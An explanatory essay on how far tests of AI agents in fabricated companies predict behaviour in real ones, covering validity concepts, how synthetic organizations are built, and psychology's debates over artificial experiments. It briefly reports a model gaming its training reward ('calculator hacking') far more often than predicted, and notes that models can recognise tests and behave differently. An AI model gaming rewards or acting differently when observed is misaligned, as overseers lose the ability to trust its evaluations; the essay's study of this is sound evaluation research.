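# Do Tests in Fabricated Companies Predict How AI Agents Behave in Real Ones?

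## What is a synthetic organization, and what would make a test in one valid?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as email, databases and web pages. Testers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Office tasks need a company as their setting, and testers usually invent one. A synthetic organization is an invented company with staff, customers, sales records, support tickets and documents, and sometimes simulated people who reply when the agent writes to them.

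Testers run agents in fabricated companies to learn how the agents would behave in real ones. How well this works is unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, lists as an open question in AI evaluation how well tests before deployment predict an AI system's functionality, risks and impacts afterwards.

### One task in an invented company

*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of fictional companies that the firm Eon generates for testing agents. In one question, the agent must identify the customer account with the largest open pipeline, meaning the highest total value of sales opportunities still in progress, and find how many minutes of recorded calls there are with that account.

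The sales opportunities are stored in a simulator of Salesforce, a product in which companies keep customer and sales records. The calls are stored in a simulator of Gong, which records sales conversations. The agent starts out knowing none of this and has three tools: one lists the available systems, one describes the tools in a given system, and one runs whichever of those tools the agent picks. Through these three, the agent can reach roughly 290 tools. It has to find where the opportunities are, retrieve the open ones, add them up by account and pick the largest total. The call system does not show Salesforce's account numbers, so the agent must match calls to the account through the participants' email addresses before adding up the minutes. It may take 25 turns and make 40 tool calls, and each tool response can hold at most 8,000 characters. At the end, a program compares the agent's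 answer with an answer key that software has computed from the same records, and it gives no partial credit.

Answering this question takes little insight, but the work is long and easy to get wrong. Gruenbaum and colleagues tested nine models, some of which now have successors, on 33 questions. This question, or one like it, was among the five hardest for seven of the models. Average accuracy across all nine was 92.6% on simple filtering and 3.7% on questions that chain several look-ups together.

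### Why testers do not simply use a real company

Testers usually fabricate companies because real records are confidential. The records an office agent would work on belong to a company's customers, and the company can rarely share them with a tester. *eVerse*, Salesforce's account of a tool that fabricates customer records, cites privacy rules such as the EU's GDPR. It adds that masking the sensitive parts of real records also removes their complexity and volume, so an agent may look better on the masked copy than on the original. *MiniCorp* (2026), which describes a simulated office run by agents, also notes that company records covering long periods are scarce and expensive to acquire.

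Real records also come without an answer key. To know how often an agent is right on live data, someone has to work out every answer by hand, such as the call minutes for the account with the largest pipeline. In a generated company, software works out the answers. The tester can also remove ambiguous cases. For example, Gruenbaum and colleagues drop the pipeline question from any company in which two accounts tie for first place. This is fair to the agent, but it leaves out a case in which a real sales manager would still want an answer.

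Testing in a real company is also risky because an agent with permission to issue refunds or send email can make mistakes that are hard to undo. Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help You at Work?*, built an invented company at Fujitsu Research so that firms could try out agents before giving them access to real data. One of its 500 tasks is to create a code repository and notify the employee's manager, which is harmless because the manager is fictional. Eon's simulators reject every request to change a record, so the pipeline question tests only reading and arithmetic.

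Testers also need to repeat a test exactly. A working company's records change by the hour, so an agent tested on Tuesday would face different records from one tested on Monday. Eon generates each company from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same records. It gives every run its own copy, so the data cannot be the reason two agents score differently.

The four reasons explain why testers fabricate data. They would hold even if the invented company resembled no real one, so they don't show whether the results apply to real companies.

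### Valid for which claim?

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) follows a tradition in psychological testing that treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, rather than of the test itself. The paper expresses this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. A stronger inference needs more assumptions, and each assumption needs evidence.

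The most modest inference from a test is about how the model would perform on other questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for this inference: the test data are independent of the model, so developers may not train on them; the questions are independent random draws from the population of questions the tester cares about; and there are enough questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions asked, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider set of similar questions.

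Even this step leaves considerable uncertainty. The best model in Eon's comparison answered 76.8% of the 33 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 61.6% to 90.9%, and only three of the 36 pairs of models differed reliably. Those figures also describe a single generated company. A real firm's questions, and the records behind them, come from a different population, so the second condition fails, and adding more invented questions would not fix that. Generalizing from the invented company to the real one requires a different kind of evidence, and researchers use several terms for what that evidence has to show.

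Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can observe directly, from a construct, which is abstract and must be measured indirectly. The share of 33 questions answered correctly is a criterion, while competence with business records is a construct. In the pipeline task, an agent might understand the question perfectly but use up its 40 tool calls before reaching the answer. Its score would then partly reflect how efficiently it used those calls, not only its competence with business records. Of the 891 runs in Eon's comparison, 106 ended before the model gave any answer.

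Benchmark builders often haven't examined this link. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers language-model tests of every sort, so its figures may not hold for tests in synthetic organizations.

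Ecological validity, in current use, is the degree to which findings from a test setting hold in the everyday setting it represents. *The Illusion of Evaluation*, by Palia, Gully and Brooks of Microsoft (2026), lists several dimensions of it, including workflow, data, users, permissions, incentives, time horizons and consequences. A synthetic organization can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, Eon's companies may have realistic sales figures, but agents there cannot alter records, so they never face the consequences of a wrong change.

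Predictive validity is the measured relation between test scores and later performance in real use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) similarly describes it as whether a score predicts performance in deployment. To establish it, a researcher needs two numbers for each agent, one from the test and one from the job. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks in a test and their ranks on tasks outside it. By that definition, a benchmark could have predictive validity if its rankings held on new tasks from the same invented company, even if they did not hold in a real one.

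Distribution shift is a difference between the data an agent is tested on and the data it encounters in use, and it can lower scores even when the two look alike. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, by following the original procedure for collecting pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, which the researchers attributed to subtle differences in collection. If a careful copy of a dataset can change scores that much, a company written from scratch most likely would too.

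### Four things a score might predict

The image models did worse on the rebuilt test, but their ranking stayed the same. A test can therefore predict how models rank without predicting how well they will perform. For office agents, it helps to separate four predictions: their success rate in real use, their ranking, their kinds of failure, and their harmful conduct.

Suppose a firm tests three agents in an invented company and then measures them on its own work, which is unusual. The figures here are made up.

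| Agent | Success in the invented company | Success in the real company | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| B | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The benchmark ranks the agents correctly, and the linear correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.99, so its predictive validity is excellent by the usual statistics. Yet every success rate is wrong by 20 points or more. A manager who expected agent A to fail on 20 tasks in 100 will see it fail on 45, and will need more than twice the staff time for checking and repair. If the firm lets agents work unsupervised only above 60%, A and B qualify on their test scores, but none of the three qualifies on its real success rate. Subtracting 25 points would correct the figures for A and B but overcorrect C, and finding that number requires measuring an agent in the real company. A test could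 also underestimate success rates, for instance if it allowed fewer tool calls than the firm would.

Some evidence suggests that model rankings can carry over from simulated organizations to real ones. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) had language models forecast the effects of changes in simulated bank call centers, and then of 33 changes that real organizations had made. The two rankings of the models agreed closely, though part of the agreement seems to come from how well each model estimates its own uncertainty. The study tested only forecasting, so it does not show whether rankings of agents at carrying out office tasks would hold up equally well.

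A single score also hides how an agent fails, which can matter more to a firm than a few points of accuracy. In Eon's comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7%, a difference well within the noise. In 99 attempts, Claude Opus 5 gave one wrong answer, refused 10 questions it could have answered, and produced no usable answer in 21 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol always answered or declined, but 17 of its answers were wrong. A firm that acts on the answers without checking them would much prefer Claude Opus 5's pattern, because it would notice a missing figure but not a false one.

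Salesforce used test failures in one fabricated company to improve its agent. The standard agent answered nearly 35% of the test queries. Engineers traced the failures to questions sent to the wrong function, functions left half built, and functions that did not exist. After one round of repairs, accuracy was about 70%. The diagnosis may well carry over to customers, because a function missing from the agent would be missing for all of them. The 70% is a weaker guide, because Salesforce doesn't describe testing the repaired agent on a separate set of queries that played no part in the repairs. Palia and colleagues make the general point that a verified failure shows that something can happen, but not how often it will.

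Harmful conduct needs separate treatment mainly because it can be so rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations give limited evidence of how often misbehavior will occur after release. Their method replays real conversations with a new model. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward the model receives in training. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate in use was 35.2. Even at the higher rate, a benchmark of 500 tasks would find at least one case in only about one run out of six, so a clean result on a test of that size is weak evidence of safety. But Palia and colleagues point out that one confirmed case of serious harm can justify a repair before anyone knows how often it occurs.

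### Who relies on these tests

AI laboratories use tests to choose between versions of a model, which only requires the tests to rank the versions correctly. To decide whether to release a model, they also need to know what harm it might do and how often. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list work tasks in simulated offices among the common kinds of evaluation, and note that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such evaluations.

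While building a product, software vendors need to know what kinds of failure it is prone to. Once they start making promises about it, they need to know its success rate. Buyers need a ranking of agents to draw up a shortlist, but they need an agent's success rate on their own records to decide whether to use it. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) warns public bodies that an agent that succeeds on a simplistic benchmark may struggle with ambiguous letters from citizens.

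Safety evaluators, who care far more about harmful conduct than about an agent's average success rate, have begun to work in the same fabricated settings. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses companies made by the generator used for the pipeline question. These evaluators need to know whether an agent that behaves well toward invented customers would behave the same way toward real ones.

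## How is a fictional company built?

Builders of a fictional company for testing agents have to make its records consistent, so that a customer named in an email also appears in the sales database. They also have to know the right outcome of every task. Some builders write each task by hand and add the records it needs. Others plan the company's history before generating its documents. A third group generates one set of facts and displays it through many products, and a fourth simulates the business day by day and keeps the resulting records.

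### Building by hand

In *The Agent Company*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) invented a software startup for agents to work in. They run four office programs on their own servers: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for tracking tasks and RocketChat for messages. They filled these with data from real software projects and wrote the rest themselves. A staff list gives each employee a role, responsibilities and chat channels. Sarah Johnson, for example, is the 42-year-old chief technology officer. When the agent messages one of these simulated employees, a language model given that employee's profile writes the reply.

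To choose tasks, Xu and colleagues began with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. They looked for occupations with many workers and high pay, and dropped those that need physical work, such as nursing. They settled on a software company because it would also cover management, administration and finance. They drew the individual tasks from O*NET's lists, their own experience, and brainstorming with language models.

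One task asks the agent to complete a section of a US tax form. The figures are in two files, and the agent should message the finance director, David Wong, about two ambiguous questions. The agent earns five points if all 16 answers on the form are right and three if it contacted Wong. Its score on a task is:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if it passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

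An agent that collects half the points without finishing therefore scores 25%, because half of the score depends on complete success.

Building 175 tasks this way took 20 people about 3,000 hours over more than two months, or about 17 hours a task. For each task, the builder wrote the instruction, the checkpoints, any missing records, a script that sets up the starting state, and a grading program. The builder then had to supply a screenshot showing that a correct solution received full marks.

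With templates, the same kind of manual work yields many more tasks. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tests agents on customer records in Salesforce, using tasks that experts validated. It has 8,560 tasks made from 19 templates over 25 database tables, or about 450 per template on average, according to *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026). More variants measure those 19 kinds of work more precisely, but they don't cover other kinds. Some tasks also require the agent to gather information through conversation. In 2025, leading agents completed around 35% of these, compared with around 58% of tasks posed in a single turn.

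Malay and colleagues built their test by hand on a larger scale. More than 160 contributors produced 164 database tables and 1,150 tasks. For each task, an annotator wrote a plan and carried it out in the test system, recording every step as a correct run.

### Planning the company's history first

*WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) starts from a short document that summarizes what a team did over several months. For one of its four companies, this was the official October 2025 release notes for VS Code, a code editor. A language model uses the document to invent a company with 20 to 25 employees and divides the project into five to ten large pieces of work. It splits each of these into five to ten tasks lasting a week or two, and records which tasks must finish before others can begin. It then writes a diary entry for every task and working day, stating who did what,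 what held them up and who solved the problem.

These diaries are the hidden record of what happened. A language model uses them to write questions with answers, such as which follow-up tasks are still open on a project. A separate check compares each answer with the diaries and rejects or rewrites any answer the diaries do not support. The model writes the emails, which are all the agent sees, only after the answers are final. The emails may add detail but may not change any answer.

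Sutradhar and colleagues rejected the more obvious approach of giving simulated employees goals and letting them write to one another, because such exchanges tend to lose coherence and go off on tangents. With that approach, someone would also have to work out the answers from the finished emails, which is the task the agent faces.

The software adds distractors to make the emails harder to search. Some are routine, such as out-of-office replies. Others are misleading, and either come from an invented team whose project has a similar name or form a thread where a later message corrects someone's mistake. A language model checks the misleading ones, and the software keeps them only if they don't change any answer.

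The resulting correspondence is sparse. The company based on the VS Code notes has 142 emails among 23 employees over 100 days, partly because the software writes a single thread per task. It also skips any day without progress notes, collaboration or obstacles, to avoid messages with no content, which are common in real inboxes.

Sutradhar and colleagues let a language model invent both the facts and the sentences, whereas Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge*, leaves only the sentences to the model. Ordinary code tracks who is on call, who owns each support or engineering ticket, which incidents are open and how healthy the company's systems are. Language models propose events for the day, and fixed rules accept or reject them. For instance, the rules don't allow a celebration while system health is below 40 out of 100.

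Code also sets how much work each engineer can take on. Capacity is normally 6. It falls by 1.5 for an engineer on call and by 2 for one whose stress score exceeds 80, so an engineer in both situations has a capacity of 2.5. Stress spreads from overworked employees to the colleagues they deal with most. The company's problems therefore come from formulas that the builder can inspect.

When something happens, the simulation's code records it in a permanent log and gives the facts to a language model, which turns them into a chat message, a ticket comment or a report. The code never reads facts back from that text. If the model writes a favorable review of a colleague's code but marks the review form "changes requested", the simulation goes ahead with the changes. The log is still correct, but an agent that read only the review would be misled.

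Flynt compared this method with a chain of language models, each writing from the previous document, on ten incidents. Documents written from the log scored almost 1 for fidelity to the logged facts, 0.46 higher than those from the chains. Once a model in a chain had invented a fact, later documents repeated it. Flynt's design also lets a builder ask about things that did not happen, because simulated customers write only when the state of the company gives them a reason. If no email exists, the builder knows that the customer had no reason to write.

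### Showing one company through many products

Eon's method, which produced the question about the account with the largest pipeline, starts with a single set of linked records covering the company's employees, its customers and their dealings with each other. Gruenbaum and colleagues call this an entity graph.

Software generates the workforce first. A 200-person company at one stage of growth has a fifth of its staff in sales and a third in engineering. Each employee has a manager, a hiring date and a country with its own holidays. Some employees have already left, but the records they created remain in their names, because offices regularly have to sort out what former employees still own. The software then creates about twenty customers for each salesperson. Next it adds contacts, deals, documents, messages, support tickets and recorded calls, in an order that lets each record refer to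 earlier ones.

Eon has built simulators of 66 products, which do not exchange data with each other. Each one rebuilds the whole company from the same seed and stores only what the real product would hold, in that product's format. A recorded call appears in the Gong simulator with its transcript, and in the Salesforce simulator as an activity logged against the customer. If the company does not use Gong, the call still takes place, but Salesforce contains no link to a recording. A builder can therefore change which software the company uses without changing what happens in the business.

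Code generates the tickets, messages and transcripts by filling in templates. Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that text made this way cannot fully match the diversity and error patterns of human writing. Code also generates the questions, so a new question template immediately produces a question and a computed answer for each of the 83 companies in the collection.

Eon builds a company's internal databases, such as an analytics warehouse, in the opposite direction. A person writes the questions first, and a language model designs tables that could answer them. Code then inserts a set number of rows that satisfy each question's conditions. It also adds some dirty values, such as inconsistent capitalization, but leaves unchanged the names and numbers that these databases share with the entity graph.

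### Simulating the business day by day

Real company data are often confusing because of their history. For example, a company may have two nearly identical tables because someone replaced one during an upgrade and never deleted the old one. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) try to reproduce this confusion by simulating the events that cause it.

The user describes a business and chooses the kinds of difficulty the data should contain. A language model proposes event types, which the user can edit before approving. Some are routine, such as daily sales, and others disrupt the routine, such as policy changes. Software translates each type into a program made from twelve basic operations, which include creating a table, inserting rows and writing a document. A scheduler places the events on a calendar, and an engine carries them out in date order. The engine records every operation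 in a log that the tested agent never sees.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a coffee shop that trades for 14 days. The user asks for a table whose structure changes over time and for business rules that appear only in documents.

On Days 1 and 2, the engine adds each sale to a table called transactions, which has no column for milk. On Day 3 the shop upgrades its menu and starts recording which milk a customer chooses. The engine saves the old table as a frozen copy named transactions_v1, adds a milk_choice column to the live table, and writes a memo announcing the change. The milk_choice column stays empty for earlier sales. On Day 10 the shop adopts a policy on staff drinks, which the till records at $0, and a second memo explains the policy.

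By Day 14 the live table might include the following rows, which are made up:

| Day | Drink | Amount | milk_choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Latte | $5 | (empty) |
| 5 | Latte | $5 | oat |
| 11 | Latte | $0 | oat |
| 12 | Latte | $5 | whole |

A tester can now ask how many oat-milk drinks the shop sold to paying customers. The correct query filters for milk_choice = "oat" and amount > 0, and finds one drink. An agent that overlooks the policy on staff drinks will answer two. An agent that opens the frozen copy will find no milk column, and if it uses that copy to add up revenue, it will miss every sale after the changeover.

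The empty values let the tester ask a harder question, such as what share of paid drinks since the menu change contained oat milk. The agent has to get the date of the change from the memo and leave out the sale on Day 2. The right answer is one half, but an agent that treats the empty value as "not oat" will answer one third.

The frozen copy, the empty values and the memo all come from the same event, so they are consistent about what changed and when. Other tools start with a clean database and damage it afterwards, so an agent may find a half-empty column that nothing in the company explains.

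Zhang and colleagues generated seven companies and 256 tasks this way. The largest company, a regional coffee chain, has about 1,400 tables and as many documents. About 7% of the steps in the company's programs produced output that broke their specification, mostly documents with figures, codes or column descriptions that conflict with the data. Zhang and colleagues argue that the answers are unaffected, because software computes them from the finished database and checks them against the log. However, an agent that trusted a faulty document could still lose marks.

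### What a known answer rules out

All these builders need a right answer they can defend, so they plant the facts that settle each question and control contradictions that might cast doubt on the answer. If the answer key is unreliable, a low score may reflect mistakes in the key as much as mistakes by the agent.

Malay and colleagues let an agent take any valid route through a task, but each task must have a single correct final state. In one of their examples, the agent must attach a help article to a support case and email the customer. Company policy determines which of three labels to use, depending on how the agent found the article. The grader searches the database for that article, that label and that email address, so an agent that picked the wrong label fails.

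This requirement tends to exclude unclear requests. When a question in the coffee chain could mean rounding tax on each sale or on the total, a difference of 24 to 35 cents, Zhang and colleagues' software added wording until only one reading remained. Gruenbaum and colleagues drop pipeline questions whose answers are tied for the same reason. An employee given the original question would have to notice the ambiguity, then ask someone or make a sensible choice. A test doesn't measure whether an agent can do this if the builder has already removed the ambiguity.

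Unresolved disagreements are also scarce. In the email threads that Sutradhar and colleagues add as distractors, the true version always replaces the mistaken one. Eon rejects any internal database in which a shared value differs from the entity graph. In a real company, the sales and finance departments may for years report different revenue for the same quarter, each for its own reasons. An agent there has to find out why the figures differ and decide which one the person asking needs.

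A third omission is unrecorded knowledge. Sutradhar and colleagues observe that much of the relevant context in a real company is in people's heads or in conversations that no one wrote down. Zhang and colleagues discard any question whose evidence does not appear in the tables, documents or data catalog. Hand-built companies with simulated colleagues can include some of this knowledge, as in the tax task, where the agent must consult Wong, but the builder still decides in advance whom the agent should ask.

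Finally, designers of fictional companies tend to leave out work without a checkable result. Xu and colleagues describe their tasks as generally "on the more straightforward side" because programs have to grade them. They excluded creative work such as thinking up new products or designing a system's architecture.

Builders can still include questions that have no answer. Eon uses twelve questions to test work across several systems. Two of them ask for information that no system stores, such as a customer-satisfaction score, and the agent should reply that it cannot answer. Malay and colleagues include 30 impossible tasks. Builders can easily write the answer key for such cases because they know exactly what is missing. Writing one for a question on which well-informed employees would disagree is much harder.

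### Checking the answer key

Even a computed answer can be unfair. In an early version of one Eon question, the answer key matched calls to customers by an internal record number that agents cannot see, so no agent could have obtained the correct result. Gruenbaum and colleagues now run a separate check that reads each fact back through the same tools the agent has.

A question can also be easier than it looks. Suppose an agent must count the computing jobs that failed, ran in the northern region and have not been deleted. Twelve jobs meet all three conditions. If those are the only failed jobs in the database, an agent that checks only for failure will still get the right answer. Eon's software therefore adds near-miss records, which meet every condition but one. In this made-up example, it might add three deleted northern jobs that failed, three undeleted failures from other regions, and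 three undeleted northern jobs that succeeded. An agent that ignores deletion would then count 15, and one that checks only for failure would count 18.

To confirm that the near misses work, Gruenbaum and colleagues run what they call "deliberately lazy solvers" on each question. One drops a condition, another reads only one table when the question requires two, and another totals all the rows without filtering them. If any solver gets exactly the right answer, the builders change the data or replace the question. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues check questions that combine several difficulties by removing one part of the query at a time to confirm that the answer changes.

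These checks make it more likely that a correct answer reflects careful work. They also mean that the builder determines how often carelessness leads to a wrong answer. In a real database, the number of near misses depends on the business, so an agent that skips a condition may still answer correctly more or less often than it would in the test.

Other checks look for defects in the answer key. Eon's software searches for questions whose wording gives away the answer and for averages that have no tolerance for rounding. Zhang and colleagues have several language models write queries independently and debate any differences, citing the hidden log as evidence.

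One such dispute concerned the number of Bronze loyalty members at the coffee chain on August 21. The draft key gave 880, based on the current membership table. But according to the log, an event on August 26 had overwritten members' levels, and a table of past levels gave the correct figure, 826. Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake in all 12 attempts. If the builders had checked the draft key against a strong model's answers, they would have confirmed the wrong figure.

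Grading can be wrong even when the answer key is correct. Zhang and colleagues manually checked the 54 failed runs on three tasks that every model failed, and found that 53 contained the right answer in a different format, such as names where the key had identification numbers. Across all the tasks, format differences caused 56% of Claude Opus 5.5's failed runs in the setting where it worked directly with files, and accepting such answers raised its accuracy there to 94%.

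### Organizations that keep running

Some newer builders let simulated employees do their own work. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) turns a short description of an organization into a staff of language models with separate roles, files and permissions. These simulated employees hold meetings, delegate work to assistants, send drafts back for revision and follow up on unfinished work. One twelve-person firm began with 27 files and produced another 470 over 181 simulated days.

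Tasks come from requests that arise during this work. Wei and colleagues select a request, edit it to stand alone, and package it with the files the responsible employee could see at the time. One task is to compare two ways to hold a part in place during machining, with a spreadsheet and the code behind its calculations. Several different spreadsheets could be good answers.

Since no log contains the right answer to such a task, Wei and colleagues grade each of their 406 tasks with a rubric that averages about 12 criteria. A language model drafted the criteria, and 71 experts gave feedback on the tasks and rubrics. Rubrics allow them to test professional work that the other methods tend to exclude. But a score depends on whether the criteria capture good work and whether the grader applies them properly, and the experts did not review the agents' individual answers. The agent also works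 on a fixed copy of the files, so the organization stops running when the test begins.

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) also uses a computed answer but does not give the agent its task. The software simulates six months of dated events in a company and reconstructs one employee's mail, chats, calendar, files and business systems as they stood on a particular day. The agent has to find out what that employee needs to do and then do it.

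In one illustration, three training runs of a machine-learning model have finished, and an engineer must recommend one. Run B has the lowest error, but the laboratory allows employees to compare runs only if the runs used the same training data, and Run B used more, so the correct choice is Run A. The agent must find the request among the engineer's other messages, check what data each run used, and email the team's lead. Software grades discovery by checking whether the agent cited the message containing the request. It grades the work itself by comparing the workspace before and after the agent acts.

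Because software computes the outcomes in advance, the usual restrictions apply again. Chen and colleagues check that every request states what its answer depends on, such as who should receive a report. Unlike in tests with isolated tasks, an agent handles all of an employee's tasks for the day in the same workspace, so one task can change a customer record that another depends on, and the stored answer to the later task may no longer be right. If the agent fails such a task, Chen and colleagues exclude it from the score. They excluded up to seven of the 120 tasks in each run.

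## Does a test have to resemble real work to predict it?

Fictional companies usually lack much of what makes office work hard, such as ambiguous requests and departments that disagree. A test without these features may still be useful. Licensing authorities, for example, screen drivers with an eye chart, which looks nothing like a road. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how closely a test must resemble the situation it represents, and since the 1950s they have tested managers in invented offices.

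### What ecological validity first meant

Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term "ecological validity", used it more narrowly than people do now. He meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the fact that the cue indicates, as Holleman, Hooge and colleagues explain in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (2020). Gray hair, for example, is a cue to age. If the two correlate strongly, gray hair has high ecological validity, and people can guess ages from it fairly well.

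Offices contain such cues too. Suppose the most recently edited copy of a file is the correct one 70% of the time in a real firm, but always in an invented one. An agent that simply opens the newest copy will look reliable in the test and pick the wrong file in three cases out of ten at the firm. (The percentages are made up.)

Brunswik separately proposed that psychologists sample situations as well as people, so that each feature is as common in the experiment as in the environment of interest and occurs in the same combinations. He called this representative design. *Keep it real*, an article on cognitive neuroscience, describes the "double standard" he saw in his field, where psychologists sample people to generalize to a population but pick the tasks by hand. For office agents, representative design would mean collecting the requests that employees at certain firms receive and drawing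 test tasks from them at random.

Later psychologists merged the two ideas. In 1962, Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* credited Brunswik with the term but defined it as "appropriate generalization from the laboratory to nonexperimental situations", which is close to its meaning today.

### The argument over artificial experiments

Ulric Neisser made the broader meaning famous. In a 1976 passage that Holleman and colleagues quote, he warned that an artificial experiment may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways, which could make its results irrelevant to what psychologists want to explain. Two years later he told a conference that laboratory studies of memory had produced few discoveries and neglected questions of practical importance.

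Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, replied with a parable about chemists whose critics want them to study the chemistry of everyday life. They argue that the other sciences would have been paralyzed without laboratory methods, like astronomy with only the naked eye or physics without vacuums. They also argue that natural methods do not ensure that findings generalize. A trial of an agent in one real company has this weakness, because an agent that does well there may still do badly with another firm's files.

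*On the demise of everyday memory* (1991) objects to the comparison with chemistry because chemicals are inert, whereas living beings adapt to their surroundings and also change, select and create them. The objection applies to offices, where an agent's mistake can create the situation it faces next. If the agent emails the wrong colleague, that person may forward the message, complain or start doing unnecessary work, and a fixed set of records can't reproduce those reactions.

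The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that critics of artificial experiments often mistake their purpose. Many experiments test a prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, so they don't need to resemble daily life. An artificial experiment can also show that something is possible, even if it rarely happens. When a researcher does want to generalize, an artificial setting may strengthen the case.

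Suppose an agent fails to find a customer's open orders in an invented company with tidy records, clear instructions and no interruptions. These unrealistic features make the task easier, so the failure is a good reason to expect trouble in a messier firm. Success would be much weaker evidence that the agent could do the same task there. Other unrealistic features, such as a tight limit on tool calls or a mistaken answer key, make the task harder, and a failure caused by either would reveal little about real work. A tester therefore needs to know why the agent failed before concluding that it would struggle in a real company.

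### How subjects understand the situation

Orne worried that people behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. When an experimenter asked acquaintances for a favor and then told them to do five push-ups, they typically asked "Why?" People who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" when given the same instruction.

Orne was studying hypnosis and wanted a task so pointless that people who were not hypnotized would soon give it up. The experimenter gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on each sheet, took away the subject's watch and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the subjects did. In another version, a card told subjects to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They still tended to continue for several hours, and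 afterwards explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in a group, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure its size.

Orne argued that subjects try to work out the purpose of a study and respond in a way that supports it. He called the cues they use "demand characteristics", which include the laboratory itself, the procedure and rumors about the research. In an earlier study, he had found the expected effect only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

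Making a test's surroundings more lifelike may not make it a better predictor of real behavior. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues that how far a laboratory result generalizes depends on the meaning subjects give to the setting and to their own actions, rather than on how closely the setting resembles ordinary life. Language models can also recognize tests, so agents in an invented company with realistic records could still behave differently than they would in a real one.

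Orne thought experimenters could not eliminate demand characteristics and should study them instead, for example by asking subjects afterwards what they thought the experiment was about. He warned that the answers can mislead, because a subject who admits to having guessed the purpose may spoil the data, which neither the subject nor the experimenter wants.

### Which real world?

Holleman and colleagues think the term "ecological validity" now does more harm than good. Researchers apply it to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and even theories, usually without defining it. Some have tried to make it more systematic by rating how natural and how complex an experiment is, but Holleman and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this without first defining "natural" and "complex".

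A dispute from the late 1890s illustrates the trouble with the word "natural". Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures can't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had merely called the boxes unnatural without naming any particular defect in them.

The word "complex" is just as ambiguous. Vision researchers often use a Gabor patch, a blurred disc of stripes that a short formula describes exactly. It looks simpler than a photograph of zebras, yet most people would find the zebras easier to recognize. Similarly, a database with 1,400 tables looks complex to a person, but an agent that can search all of them in seconds may have more difficulty with a two-line message from an annoyed customer.

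Holleman and colleagues advise researchers to specify the context they want to generalize to. A researcher might study attention while people bake a cake together or sit in a waiting room, instead of "real-world attention". A tester of office agents could likewise replace "works in real companies" with a claim such as "finds overdue invoices at wholesalers with fewer than 200 employees, when a clerk checks every result". Another tester could then look for wholesalers where the claim fails.

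Even when a test has a specific target, resembling that target is not the same as predicting it. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, which concerns tests for people with schizophrenia, defines verisimilitude as the degree to which a test's demands resemble those of everyday life. Experts judge verisimilitude without any data on how patients manage at home, but such data are needed to determine whether the test predicts how they manage.

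### The in-basket test

The closest human precedent for a synthetic organization began at the US Air Force's Air University, which wanted to know whether its courses made officers better administrators. *Evaluation of Officer Performance at the Air University* (1954) describes how researchers interviewed instructors and officials, collected 500 objectives for officers' behavior and grouped them under four headings, such as foresight and flexibility. They built an eight-hour test around the objectives.

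Frederiksen, Saunders and Wand developed a test for the Command and Staff School and described it in *Research in Support of Curriculum Development in a Selected Service School* (1955). Each officer played four roles in a fictitious Air Force wing, including commander and director of personnel. He received background on the wing and its base, material from the files, and an in-basket of letters and memos for each role. He had to write the replies he would write on the job, sign letters that others had drafted, or take other suitable action. The researchers published the method in a psychology journal in 1957 as *The In-Basket Test*.

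Business soon adopted the idea. *The Business In-Basket Test* (Ward, 1959) reports on a version built with the telephone company AT&T for management training. Fifty executives and fifty trainees took it.

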